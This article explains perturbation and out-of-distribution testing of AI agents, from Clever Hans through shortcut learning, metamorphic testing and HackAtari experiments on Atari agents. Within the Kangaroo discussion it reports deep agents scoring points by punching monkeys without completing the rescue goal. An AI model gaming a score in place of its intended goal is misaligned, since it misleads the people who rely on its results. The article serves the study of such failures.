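# Perturbation and out-of-distribution testing: has an agent learned the task or only its training conditions?

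## The question the tests try to answer

Perturbation testing and out-of-distribution testing are closely related ways of finding out what an artificial agent has learned. An agent here is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions toward a goal, such as a program playing a video game, a robot carrying parcels, or a language model using software tools to handle a customer's refund. Developers train an agent in some range of situations, called its training conditions, and usually measure its success in that same range. A high score may mean that the agent has learned the task, or only that it has learned responses that work in the training conditions. Testers cannot tell which from the score alone, so they impose changes the agent was not trained for and check whether it still succeeds.

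### Clever Hans

The best-known case of the problem is Hans, a horse owned by a Berlin mathematics teacher called Wilhelm von Osten. In 1904 visitors to a courtyard in the city could watch Hans answer sums by tapping his hoof. He also seemed to read, spell, name musical notes and know the calendar. Many people suspected fraud, but Hans answered strangers when von Osten was away, and that September a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for tricks and found none.

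The psychologist Oskar Pfungst learned more by controlling what the questioner knew. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst (1911) reports that he showed the horse number cards, sometimes letting the questioner see the card and sometimes hiding it from everyone but Hans. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the answer, and in 8% of 49 trials when the questioner did not. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men repeated the trials knowing both numbers. Pfungst alternated the informed and uninformed trials so that fatigue could not explain the failures.

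Pfungst next tested Hans in large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and 6% of the 35 in which he could not. He wore the blinders in both sets of trials, so discomfort does not explain the difference. Pfungst then watched the questioners and found that the cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which they made unintentionally when the taps reached the right number. By making this movement deliberately, Pfungst could get Hans to tap any number.

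Two of the weaker controls did not rule out cues from people nearby. Von Osten had first supplied smaller blinders, and Hans kept trying to peer round them. In 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner, and he answered 72% of those correctly. Counting those trials as "not seen", as von Osten did, would suggest that the horse needed no visual signal. In the calendar test, Hans got 4 of 14 dates right, but his keeper, who was standing by, knew the days on which those four dates fell.

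Hans could have been calculating, or he could have been watching for a signal to stop tapping. Both explanations predict the same taps when an informed questioner is in plain view, so more correct answers under those conditions would not have favoured either. They predict different taps only when the questioner does not know the answer or the horse cannot see the questioner, so those were the trials worth running. Melanie Mitchell recommends this procedure to AI researchers in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a 2025 keynote lecture, and complains that they mostly neglect it.

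### Shortcuts

Machine-learning researchers use the word "shortcut" for a cue or fixed response that works in the training conditions but is not part of the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted shape.

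At least three rules fit the original pictures: judging by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Varying the size of the shapes would have ruled out the pixel-counting rule but not the position rule. A test can only rule out the explanations that its change exposes, so one successful variation is much weaker evidence than it looks.

Outside the laboratory, conditions often change without a tester changing them. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. A difference between the situations in training and those in testing or use is called a distribution shift. A single situation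 outside the training range is called out-of-distribution. An example is a cow on a beach, for a network that has seen cows only on grass.

### A delivery robot with two possible policies

A hypothetical robot delivers parcels on a floor of ten by ten squares. It always starts in the bottom-left corner, and the drop-off point is six squares to the right and six up. The robot's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into its next move. During training the robot receives a reward, a number that measures success (here, one point per parcel delivered), and the training procedure adjusts the policy to collect more reward. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell what the rule is just by looking at the network.

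Suppose training could have produced either of two policies. One compares the robot's position with the drop-off point and moves the robot toward it. The other replays the same twelve moves, six right and then six up, regardless of its surroundings. Both deliver every parcel when the robot starts in its usual corner, so both have a clean score (the success rate or reward on the original tasks) of 100%.

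A perturbation is a deliberate, limited change to the agent's situation, instructions or tools that turns the original task into a variant. Starting the robot one square further right is an example. In this variant, the policy that looks for the drop-off point reaches it in eleven moves, while the memorised route ends one square beyond it.

The choice of perturbation matters even in a world this simple. The table adds a third policy, which navigates properly but always heads for the same square, whether or not the drop-off point is there.

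| Change | Finds the drop-off point | Heads for a fixed square | Replays twelve moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Delivers | Delivers | Delivers |
| Start one square right | Delivers | Delivers | Misses |
| Start one square up | Delivers | Delivers | Crosses the drop-off point on move eleven |
| Drop-off point two squares right | Delivers | Misses | Misses |

Shifting the start upward would be a poor test if reaching the drop-off point at any moment counts as a delivery, because the memorised route would still pass over it. Exposing the policy that heads for a fixed square requires moving the drop-off point, because no change to the start will reveal it.

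The drop is the clean score minus the score on the variants. Here the memorised route drops 100 points when the start moves right, but real drops are rarely that large. It helps to know both the absolute drop and the drop relative to the clean score. An agent that goes from 80% to 60% and one that goes from 40% to 20% have both dropped 20 points, but the first has lost 25% of its clean score and the second has lost 50%.

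Some agents do succeed by memorising. The Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games used to test agents, was originally deterministic, so the same moves always produced the same game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes a program called the Brute that exploits this by finding a high-scoring sequence of moves and repeating it. In the game Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points, while a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates from the screen how much reward each action will bring, averaged 3,501. The researchers then gave the game a 25% chance at every step of repeating the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one. The Brute scored 308 and the DQN 3,123. The new rule applied during training as well as scoring, so these figures compare two ways of learning and don't measure how much a finished policy's score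 drops when the rule changes. Still, the Brute's low score under the new rule is hard to explain except by its dependence on exact repetition.

Agents with neural networks can also fail this way, despite the DQN's steadiness. In Amidar, a game resembling Pac-Man, the player earns reward by walking along line segments for the first time while avoiding enemies. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested a trained deep Q-network with one segment already filled in. This change put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, yet its reward fell about tenfold. Littman, one of the researchers, writes in the slides *Assessing the Robustness of Deep RL Algorithms* that the agent "learned a path" when it should have learned principles.

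### Why the problem is worse for agents than for classifiers

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so one mistake can put it somewhere unfamiliar, where further mistakes are more likely. A classifier, such as the network that sorted stars from moons, doesn't have this problem because its mistakes don't change which pictures it is given next.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how bad this can get when a policy learns by copying an expert. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visits, and the task lasts T steps. If errors didn't affect later steps, one would expect about Tε of them, which is one error when ε is 1% and T is 100. But the first error may lead to a state the expert never demonstrated, and the policy may then keep erring until the end. This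 can start at up to T steps and affect up to T remaining steps, so the bound on the number of errors is T²ε. With the same numbers, the bound is 100, which means an error at every step.

Quadratic growth is the worst case, though the researchers note that some problems do reach it. Their remedy is to let the half-trained policy act, ask the expert what it should have done in the states it reached, and train on those answers too. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, the total error then grows only in proportion to T. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) likewise finds that errors need not compound when the expert's data cover enough situations beyond the expert's usual path.

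An agent's actions determine which states it visits, so testing can miss its weaknesses. The delivery robot makes decisions on only twelve of the hundred squares when it starts from its usual corner, and a thousand evaluation runs from that corner will test it on the same twelve. A classifier's test set contains new pictures, but in a deterministic game with a fixed start, every run of a fixed policy that makes no random choices is identical. Witty and colleagues therefore regard the usual division into training and test data as misleading for agents, and consider good play in the training environment the weakest form of generalisation. They distinguish three kinds of state: those an agent reaches by its own choices, those it could reach but does not, and valid states that no play from the normal start can reach.

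### Predicting reliability and finding out what the agent learned

People run these tests for different reasons, and the reason should determine which changes they make. In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, a survey of more than 125 papers, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) list motives for evaluation that include gaining assurance that a system works reliably and understanding what causes its behaviour.

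A company about to deploy an agent mostly wants the assurance, so it should test with the changes the agent will meet, in roughly the same proportions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models for this purpose. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and the tests used customer-service and general assistant tasks. The researchers reworded each instruction five ways, made the software tools fail with a probability of 20%, and altered names and data formats. They measured robustness as accuracy under a change divided by accuracy without it, capped at 1. When accuracy falls, this equals one minus the relative drop.

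Most of the models scored close to the maximum when tools failed or formats changed, but rewording hurt some models much more than others, although the newest generally did a little better. Overall reliability, which in this study also includes consistency between runs and how well a model's stated confidence matches its results, improved only slightly over 24 months. These numbers are useful to a buyer, but the researchers chose the 20% failure rate rather than observing it in use. The numbers also don't show why rewording a request hurts performance.

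To find out what an agent learned, an evaluator should pick changes for which the candidate explanations predict different behavior, even if those changes almost never happen in practice. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) compares two measures of maze solving, the percentage of a set of mazes that a system solves and the size of the largest maze it solves reliably. Adding easy mazes to the set raises the percentage but doesn't change the maximum size. The maximum size is more informative about the system, but finding it requires a good understanding of what makes a maze hard.

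The two purposes can lead to opposite verdicts on the same agent. If a rail sets the delivery robot down in the same corner every morning, the memorised route is perfectly reliable, but a test with a shifted start would show that the robot never learned to find the drop-off point. Another robot may navigate well but miss its evening deliveries because its camera blurs at dusk. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes performance from competence, and the second robot's failure is one of performance.

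Burden argues that evaluation is in the end always for prediction. On that view, knowing what an agent learned is useful when conditions change in a way nobody sampled. If the warehouse owner moves the drop-off point, last year's success rate from the usual corner is no guide to what will happen, but an owner who knows that the robot replays twelve moves can tell exactly where the parcels will end up.

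## Stating the task and building fair variants

A failure on a variant counts against an agent only if the variant belongs to the task. Testers who decide this after seeing the scores can excuse almost any failure as outside the task, or hold almost any odd behaviour against the agent. It is safer to first write down what the agent should be able to do, then build the variants from that description.

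### The written claim

A useful claim gives the goal, the range of conditions over which the agent should be competent, the features of a situation that should not affect its behaviour, and the features that should. For the delivery robot, it might read:

> The robot leaves each parcel at the drop-off point within 20 moves. It can start on any square of the ten-by-ten floor, the drop-off point can be on any other square, and one trolley may stand in the way. The carpet's colour and the parcel's contents make no difference, but the positions of the drop-off point and the trolley change the robot's route.

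"Leaves each parcel" excludes a robot that only crosses the drop-off point. The longest trip on this floor takes 18 moves, so a limit of 20 leaves room for a detour round the trolley. "Any square" makes a shifted start a fair test. The owner whose rail always sets the robot down in the same corner could make a much narrower claim.

The goal deserves the most care, because it can differ from the score. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give an example from the Atari game Kangaroo. According to the game's documentation, a mother kangaroo must reach the top floor to rescue her joey from monkeys. But a player earns more points by punching monkeys than by climbing. The deep agents in the study (agents whose policy is a neural network reading the screen) reached fairly high scores without completing the levels,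 so they were competent at collecting points but not at rescuing the joey. A tester who had defined the task only as "plays Kangaroo well" would not know whether a version without monkeys was a fair variant.

### Invariance and sensitivity tests

Each feature in the claim suggests a test. An invariance test changes something that should not affect the correct behaviour, and a sensitivity test changes something that should.

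| Change | What a competent robot does | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the grey carpet with a blue one | Delivers to the same square | Invariance |
| Put books in the parcel instead of shoes | Delivers to the same square | Invariance |
| Move the drop-off point two squares right | Delivers two squares further right | Sensitivity |
| Park a trolley on the usual route | Goes round it and delivers | Sensitivity |

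A tester needs both invariance and sensitivity tests. The policy that replays twelve moves works on a carpet of any colour, so it would pass every invariance test. A robot that navigates well but has learned to recognise only grey floors would pass every sensitivity test on grey carpet but fail on blue carpet.

An agent may reasonably take different actions to reach the same result, so a test of whether its behaviour is unchanged has to compare results. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) applies this to language-model agents that book flights, arrange meetings and handle support tickets. It pairs two wordings of the same request, and the agent should reach the goal with both. For a flight, a program checks that the reservation's status is "confirmed" and that it has the right passenger. The agent is not penalised for searching in a different order or phrasing its reply differently.

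Software engineers developed this way of testing for programs whose correct output they could not look up. Chen, Cheung and Yiu described it in 1998 as metamorphic testing. The tester states how the output should change when the input changes in a known way, then checks only that relationship. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) illustrates it with a program that computes factorials (the factorial of n is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n). The program's output for n + 1 should be n + 1 times its output for n. A tester can check this for n = 1,000 without knowing the factorial of 1,000.

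In general, a metamorphic relation requires that if inputs x and y stand in relation rᵢ, a program P's outputs P(x) and P(y) stand in relation rₒ. One violation proves that P is wrong, but Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gimitest* that satisfying the relation does not prove that P is right. For example, a program that returns 0 for every input satisfies the factorial relation, since 0 is n + 1 times 0. Gross and colleagues, whose software tests policies trained by reward, also give an example for agents. If a tester doubles the gravity in a spacecraft-landing game, the policy should use more thrust. The tester can check this without working out the ideal landing.

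*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) applied the idea to language software with CheckList, a procedure for testing programs such as those that judge whether a review is favourable. It combines three kinds of test. Minimum functionality tests are simple examples of one ability, such as understanding "not". Invariance tests make changes that should leave the answer alone, such as changing the city in a restaurant review. Directional expectation tests make changes that should push the answer a particular way. For instance, adding "the soup was cold" should not make the verdict more favourable. The last two kinds need no answer key, because the tester compares the program's answers before and after the change. According to *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, 2025), CheckList revealed that commercial systems had trouble with negation and with small changes to the text. *Beyond Value* (2022) adapted the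 procedure to game-playing agents that plan ahead.

Contrast sets group the two kinds of change around a single test item. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines a contrast set as a sample of items within some small distance ε of the original, each with its own correct answer. A model is consistent on the set only if it gets every item right. For the robot, a set might contain the usual delivery and four others, with the drop-off point moved one square in each direction. The policy that replays twelve moves gets one of the five right, so it is not consistent. But an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on each of five deliveries, independently, will complete all five only 59% of the time, so a low consistency rate can come from occasional slips as well as from a shortcut.

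### When the variant is simply harder

Invariance tests assume that the change leaves the task about as hard as before. If the change makes the task harder, an agent that learned the task properly may fail too, and the tester will wrongly conclude that it relied on a shortcut. In Gupta's tests, agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 model, succeeded on 96.9% of runs with the original requests and 88.1% after Gupta reworded the requests, added irrelevant details and inserted corrections partway through. The correct booking stayed the same, but a person would also have had to read more carefully, so some of the 8.8-point drop may reflect added difficulty. Critics have raised a similar objection to GSM-Symbolic, a set of rewritten school mathematics problems, because its problems use larger numbers than the originals.

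The most convincing approach is to make the variant easier on purpose. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, did this in three simple games with obstacles. In one, a car drives through traffic on a two-lane highway. They take a traffic situation s and remove a vehicle, or move it out of the way, to create an easier situation t. Driving decisions that avoid a crash in s also avoid one in t, so if the policy gets through s but crashes in t, it could have avoided the crash.

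The argument still works when the traffic behaves randomly, provided the tester compares probabilities. Let P(s) be the probability that the policy fails from s, and P*(s) the lowest probability of failure that any policy could achieve from there. Because t is easier, P*(t) is no higher than P*(s). And P*(s) is no higher than P(s), since no policy can beat the best one. If the tests show that this policy fails more often from t than from s, then

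P*(t) ≤ P*(s) ≤ P(s) < P(t).

Some policy must therefore fail less often from t than this one does. The tester doesn't have to find it.

Estimating these probabilities takes many runs, so Eniser and colleagues also use a faster version that fixes the random numbers and compares a single run from each situation. This version is a little less reliable because a decision that causes a crash in one run may still be sensible on average.

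Such changes are often easy to find. A tester can remove an obstacle, add fuel or postpone a deadline. Eniser and colleagues advise small changes, because a policy that copes with heavy traffic will probably also cope with an empty road, so a test with that large a change is unlikely to find a failure. With small changes they found thousands of distinct avoidable failures, even in well-trained policies. Gross and colleagues found more than 100 failures on easier cases in Cart Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) shows how to generate the easier and harder situations automatically for planning problems.

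A harder variant can expose a fault in the original run by the same logic. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (2025) considers a household robot that plans a route of 20 steps. The tester replaces one step with something useless, such as raising an arm, and lets the robot plan again from there. If the new total is under 20, the original plan was wasteful.

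However, easier variants can miss a policy that replays an old route, because removing an obstacle usually leaves that route open. The robot that replays twelve moves would still pass with the trolley gone. To catch it, the tester has to move the start or the drop-off point, and then needs some other evidence that the new task is fair.

A fair variant must at least have a solution. For the delivery floor, a short program can search for a route. If the world has no randomness, finding one shows that the failure was avoidable. But a solvable variant can still be much harder than the original, like a chess problem with a forced win in thirty moves. For language-model agents, a test suite called AgentPerturb automates some of the checking.

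Training a new agent on the variant, with the same procedure and amount of practice, gives stronger evidence. If the new agent matches the original agent's clean score, the original agent's drop on the variant probably comes from what it learned, not from a limit on what that kind of agent can learn. Witty and colleagues, for example, trained agents on altered Amidar boards. This method is practical for Atari games, where training an agent takes a few hours, but hardly for a large language model. People can serve as the comparison instead, if they can attempt the task.

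### Pong and the opponent's paddle

The largest study to use people in this way grew out of a finding about agents that play Pong, a game in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down. Delfosse and colleagues had built agents called SCoBots, whose policies people can read. A SCoBot takes a list of the objects on the screen and the relations between them, such as distances, and uses a decision tree to choose its move. The researchers read the tree for Pong and found that it compared the vertical position of the agent's paddle with that of the opponent's and largely ignored the ball.

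The shortcut works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down with a slight delay. The heights of the ball and that paddle have a correlation above 99%, so the agent can reach the ball by moving to the opponent's height. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable cue.

Nobody can read an ordinary deep agent's policy like this. The researchers tried importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the network's choice. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, both the deep agents and the SCoBots fell to the level of random play. The maps had correctly shown that the opponent's paddle mattered, but not what the agents used it for.

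Delfosse and colleagues controlled for the possibility that an invisible opponent makes Pong harder. They removed the opponent from the list of objects that a SCoBot could use. The resulting agent played both the normal game and the version with the invisible opponent, so an agent doesn't need to see the opponent to play well.

A second variant, the "lazy enemy", leaves everything visible and should make the game easier for an agent that watches the ball. The source code of the Atari games is not public, so the researchers edit the game's memory while it runs. One memory cell holds the ball's horizontal speed, which is positive while the ball is travelling toward the agent. While it is positive, the researchers keep overwriting the opponent's vertical position with its previous value, so the opponent stands still. The opponent starts moving again only after the agent has returned the ball,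 so it has less time to get into position. An agent that watches the opponent's paddle instead of the ball will wait in the wrong place.

### HackAtari

The same group turned memory editing into a general tool called HackAtari. The first release, described in *HackAtari* (2024), had 50 variations on 16 games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 224 variations on over 33 games. Some variations change only colours. Others stop the traffic in Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, or line up the drifting ice blocks in Frostbite and hold them still.

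Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 32 variants of 17 games. The six deep agents were DQN, its extensions C51, i-DQN and MDQN, and two agents that adjust the policy more directly, PPO and IMPALA. The agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames each, which is more than five weeks of continuous play at normal speed. Both training and testing used the random repeated actions that defeated the Brute, so a memorised sequence of moves would not have worked. They played 30 games per agent in each condition and averaged the middle half of the scores, so that a few extreme scores would not distort the result.

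The table gives some of the results, with the clean score first. A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, from −21 to 21. A Freeway score is the number of crossings.

| Variant | DQN | C51 | PPO | IMPALA | i-DQN | MDQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy enemy | 19 → −15 | 5 → −13 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | 19 → −18 | 20 → −16 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 32 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 33 → 0 | 34 → 0 |
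| Breakout, blocks red | 123 → 144 | 41 → 23 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 | 259 → 103 | 284 → 261 |
| Breakout, player and ball red | 123 → 4 | 41 → 2 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 259 → 8 | 284 → 15 |
| Boxing, player red | 92 → −2 | 77 → −7 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 96 → −2 | 95 → −2 |

Five of the six agents went from beating the Pong opponent to losing badly against an easier one. IMPALA's score fell only from 9 to 6, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, so it may not have dropped at all. IMPALA was also much weaker than most of the others at the original game. In Freeway, most of the agents could no longer get the chicken across a road where nothing was moving. IMPALA made 35 crossings there, which shows that the variant is solvable.

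IMPALA did not always do best. In another Freeway variant, which stops the cars at the edge, IMPALA's score fell from 33 to 11, while PPO's rose from 31 to 39 and MDQN's from 34 to 40. Testing only one way of stopping the cars would have led to a wrong conclusion about at least one of the agents.

### The human comparison

To check that the variants were not simply harder, Blüml and colleagues recruited people online to play 15 of the games. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a score for another 15 minutes, and then played one variant for 15 minutes. The paper reports both 128 and 134 participants. The first figure is the right one to use, because 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions. The paper does not explain the 134.

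People improved on 13 of the 15 variants. The deep agents did far worse, including IMPALA, the sturdiest of them. The reported count is that IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15. The published raw scores give nine, and the difference may come from the study's measure of change, which first subtracts the score of an agent that acts at random:

change = [(variant score − random score on variant) − (clean score − random score on original)] ÷ |clean score − random score on original|

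On this measure, −100% means the agent has lost all of its advantage over random play. Subtracting the random-play score makes sense because random button-pressing earns points in some games, and a variant may make those points easier or harder to get.

The human results rule out the simplest objection, that the variants are so hard anyone would do worse. But there are several reasons to be cautious about the size of the gap.

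People always played the variant last, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. They had spent at most half an hour with the game before the variant, and beginners improve quickly at that stage. If half the participants had played the variant first, the researchers could have separated the effects of the change and of practice. People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes on the variant, whereas the agents' policies stayed fixed. The 128 people were spread over 15 games, so each game had only eight or nine players on average.

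Blüml and colleagues picked 15 variants on which most agents had done badly, which is a reasonable way to find out whether difficulty caused those failures. Because the sample wasn't random, "10 of 15" doesn't estimate how often IMPALA would fail on easier games in general.

People's scores also fell on two games. The researchers define a simplification as a variant on which people do at least as well as before, so those two don't qualify. The human control was useful here because some of the changes are hard to judge from a description. For example, Bank Heist with two police cars, on which all five deep agents tested scored 0, doesn't sound easier than the original, and neither does Ms. Pac-Man with a different maze.

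Another problem with the colour changes is that the people saw a colour picture, while the PPO agents saw a small grey one, 84 pixels on each side. A red boxer that is obvious in colour may be hard to make out in grey. If so, a person's success would not show that the agent had enough information to succeed. The test should be solvable from the agent's own observations, and a tester can check the contrast in the grey picture.

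The variants also differ in how hard they are relative to the original game. In Star Gunner, a shooting game, one variant makes the flying enemies stand still. DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031 and IMPALA's from 166,881 to 878,106, presumably because still targets are easier to hit. PPO's score fell from 29,288 to 4,244. That 86% drop understates the failure, since a competent player should have scored much higher than before. In Kangaroo, the drop may overstate the failure. The "no danger" variant switches off the monkeys and their coconuts, and PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0. Removing the monkeys makes the joey easier to reach, but if PPO had learned to score by punching them, like the agents that Delfosse and colleagues studied, it also removes PPO's main source of points. The score of 0 usefully shows that PPO doesn't rescue the joey, but PPO already had this failing in the original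 game, where its high score hid it.

### Agents that work with objects

Blüml and colleagues also tested whether agents would do better if they received descriptions of objects instead of raw pictures. They tested agents that see masks marking each object's location, agents that receive lists of object positions, and the SCoBots. On average, the performance of these agents dropped less than that of agents given raw pictures. The SCoBots had the smallest overall drop of any agent, about 20% on a scale from random play to expert human play.

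In Boxing, the advantage comes from removing colour from the input, which prevents an agent from relying on colour but not on position. When the researchers coloured the player red, PPO playing from ordinary pictures fell from 99 to −1, while a version that saw only masks, which contained no colour, scored 96 both before and after. But when they swapped the boxers' positions, the mask version fell to −65, while ordinary PPO still scored 57. In Pong, the SCoBots had learned the shortcut too, until the researchers took the opponent off their list of objects.

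The study's title is broader than its findings. The researchers define "intelligence" in a footnote as the ability to adapt to structural simplifications of this kind of game. The evidence is strong for that ability and for agents trained on a single unvarying game. Lazy-enemy Pong is the most persuasive case because the shortcut is specific, the variant was designed to break it, and an independent demonstration shows that an agent can play without it. For most of the other variants, we can tell from the scores that something went wrong, but not which cue the agent relied on.

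### Accepting a variant

Before running a variant, a tester should be able to answer yes to each of these questions.

1. Does the written claim cover these conditions?
2. Is the correct result on record, including whether it should differ from the original?
3. Would at least one plausible shortcut fail here?
4. Has a person, a program or another agent solved the variant using only what the tested agent can observe?
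5. Is there evidence that it is no harder than the original, from its construction, from an agent trained on it, or from people who played the two versions in a balanced order?
6. Does the score still measure the goal, with the same opportunities to earn points?

A variant that fails question 5 can still measure how an agent copes with harder conditions, but a drop in performance on it is weak evidence of a shortcut.

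## Starting the agent in states it would not reach itself

Some variants keep the rules and visuals the same and change only the state in which the agent takes over. Testers can do this in several ways, each of which reveals some kinds of memorising and misses others.

### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

Witty and colleagues call a state on-policy if the agent reaches it by its own choices, off-policy if the agent could reach it but doesn't, and unreachable if it is valid but no play from the normal start can produce it. A state is valid if the rules of the game still determine what happens next, so a screen of random dots doesn't count. For the delivery robot, being on a square beside its usual route is an off-policy state, and a floor with the drop-off point in a new place is unreachable because the robot can't move the drop-off point.

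In one example, an agent moves through a small grid, always starting on the same square on the left. Each move takes it one column to the right, either straight or diagonally up or down. It earns a reward of 1 at a goal square. Because it can never move left or vertically, it cannot reach the corners above and below its start or a pocket behind a wall. It could still reach the goal from the upper-left corner, so a competent agent placed there should do so.

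This agent stores what it learns in a lookup table, with a separate entry for each square and move. If it explores until it has tried every square it can reach, it will choose well on all of them, including squares its final route never crosses, even though nothing it learned about one square carries over to any other. It would pass every on-policy and off-policy test. But the entries for the upper-left corner, which it can't reach, are still blank, so only starting the agent there would distinguish the table from a rule such as "head for the goal".

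Unreachable states are also useful to testers who have only the finished agent. These testers can't know which off-policy states the agent visited in training, but if training always began from the normal start, an unreachable state is certain to be new to the agent.

Witty and colleagues also define what it means to do well in a state s. Let v̂(s) be the future reward the agent predicts, v(s) the reward it goes on to collect on average, and v*(s) the most any policy could collect. For small tolerances δ and β, the agent should satisfy

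|v̂(s) − v(s)| < δ and v*(s) − v(s) < β.

An agent succeeds in a state if it predicts roughly how much reward it will collect from there and collects nearly as much as possible. Success is called repetition in on-policy states, interpolation in off-policy states, and extrapolation in unreachable states. For interpolation and extrapolation, both conditions must hold for every possible first move. The highest achievable expected reward from a state, v*(s), is unknown for most Atari games, so in practice the experiments measure the reward collected and the error in the prediction.

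### Idle starts, sticky actions and the Brute

The easiest way to vary the start is to have the agent do nothing for a random number of steps, during which the other objects in the game usually move. According to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, this has no effect in Freeway, and in any game the play after the wait is as deterministic as before. If the wait lasts between 0 and 30 steps, there are only 31 possible starts, and a program could memorise a good sequence of moves for each.

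The Brute still performs well under idle starts. This program keeps a tree of the games it has played and follows the best branch found so far, occasionally making a random move to look for a better one. In a deterministic game, past moves determine what is on the screen, so the Brute never has to interpret it and can learn a branch's score from one visit. In an earlier evaluation, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games.

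Sticky actions, the random repeats that made the Brute fail in Asterix, add uncertainty throughout the game. At the usual 25% chance of a repeat, a new action is delayed by at least three steps about 1.6% of the time. In Space Invaders, too, the Brute outscored the DQN without sticky actions but scored far below it with them.

A tester could instead replace some of the agent's actions with random ones, but this can penalize an agent that plays well. In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, one random hop can send the player over the edge. A sticky action only prolongs an action the agent chose, and an agent that anticipates the edge can cancel the move in time.

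### Neural networks that memorise mazes

Sticky actions can detect a program that ignores the screen. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether they can also detect a neural network that has memorised its training games. The agents in the study moved around mazes, collecting objects that earned points and avoiding objects that lost points, for a maximum score of 2.1. Each agent was trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes, and the best agents in every group reached the maximum score on their training mazes. On new mazes of the simplest type, the best agents with image-processing networks averaged −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000. The agents trained on 10 mazes had evidently learned little that they could use in other mazes.

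Zhang and colleagues then put the agents back in their training mazes with sticky actions, random starting squares, or both. The agents that had failed on new mazes still scored well. Even at other levels of stickiness, an agent trained on 10 mazes scored almost the same as one trained on 10,000.

In one recorded route through a maze, a sticky action carried the agent up when it had chosen to go right, so it stepped back down and chose right again. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a "soft" lookup table, meaning that the agent has memorised what to do in a particular maze but can recover from small disturbances. Starting far from the usual position can put such an agent somewhere it has not memorised what to do, although random starts did not lower the average score much.

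In a second experiment, agents memorised their training mazes in a way that changing the starting square would not expose. The researchers gave every object in each training maze a 50% chance of having its reward reversed, so an object that earned a point in one maze might lose a point in another, and there was no general rule about which objects to collect. With up to 100 training mazes, the agents still scored the maximum or very nearly so, but they scored below zero on new mazes. Agents trained on many such mazes had learned to find their way around and had also memorised which objects were good in each maze, so they could succeed from any square, and only testing them on new mazes revealed the problem. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend separate training and test sets even for games that already contain randomness.

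### Taking over from people and from other agents

Starting the agent from points in human play puts it in more varied situations than waiting does. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) introduced a version with 100 starting points per game, sampled from a professional's play. The agent takes over at each point and is scored only on the reward it collects from there. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) adopted the test because an agent that always starts from the same point might memorize sequences of actions. The paper's improved version of DQN still outperformed the original on this test.

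But in a deterministic game, 100 fixed starts still produce only 100 different games. The scores can also be hard to interpret. For example, an agent that takes over late in a game of Pong cannot reach 21 points however well it plays. And people may explore or play for fun, so their games may not be a fair sample of the situations an agent should handle.

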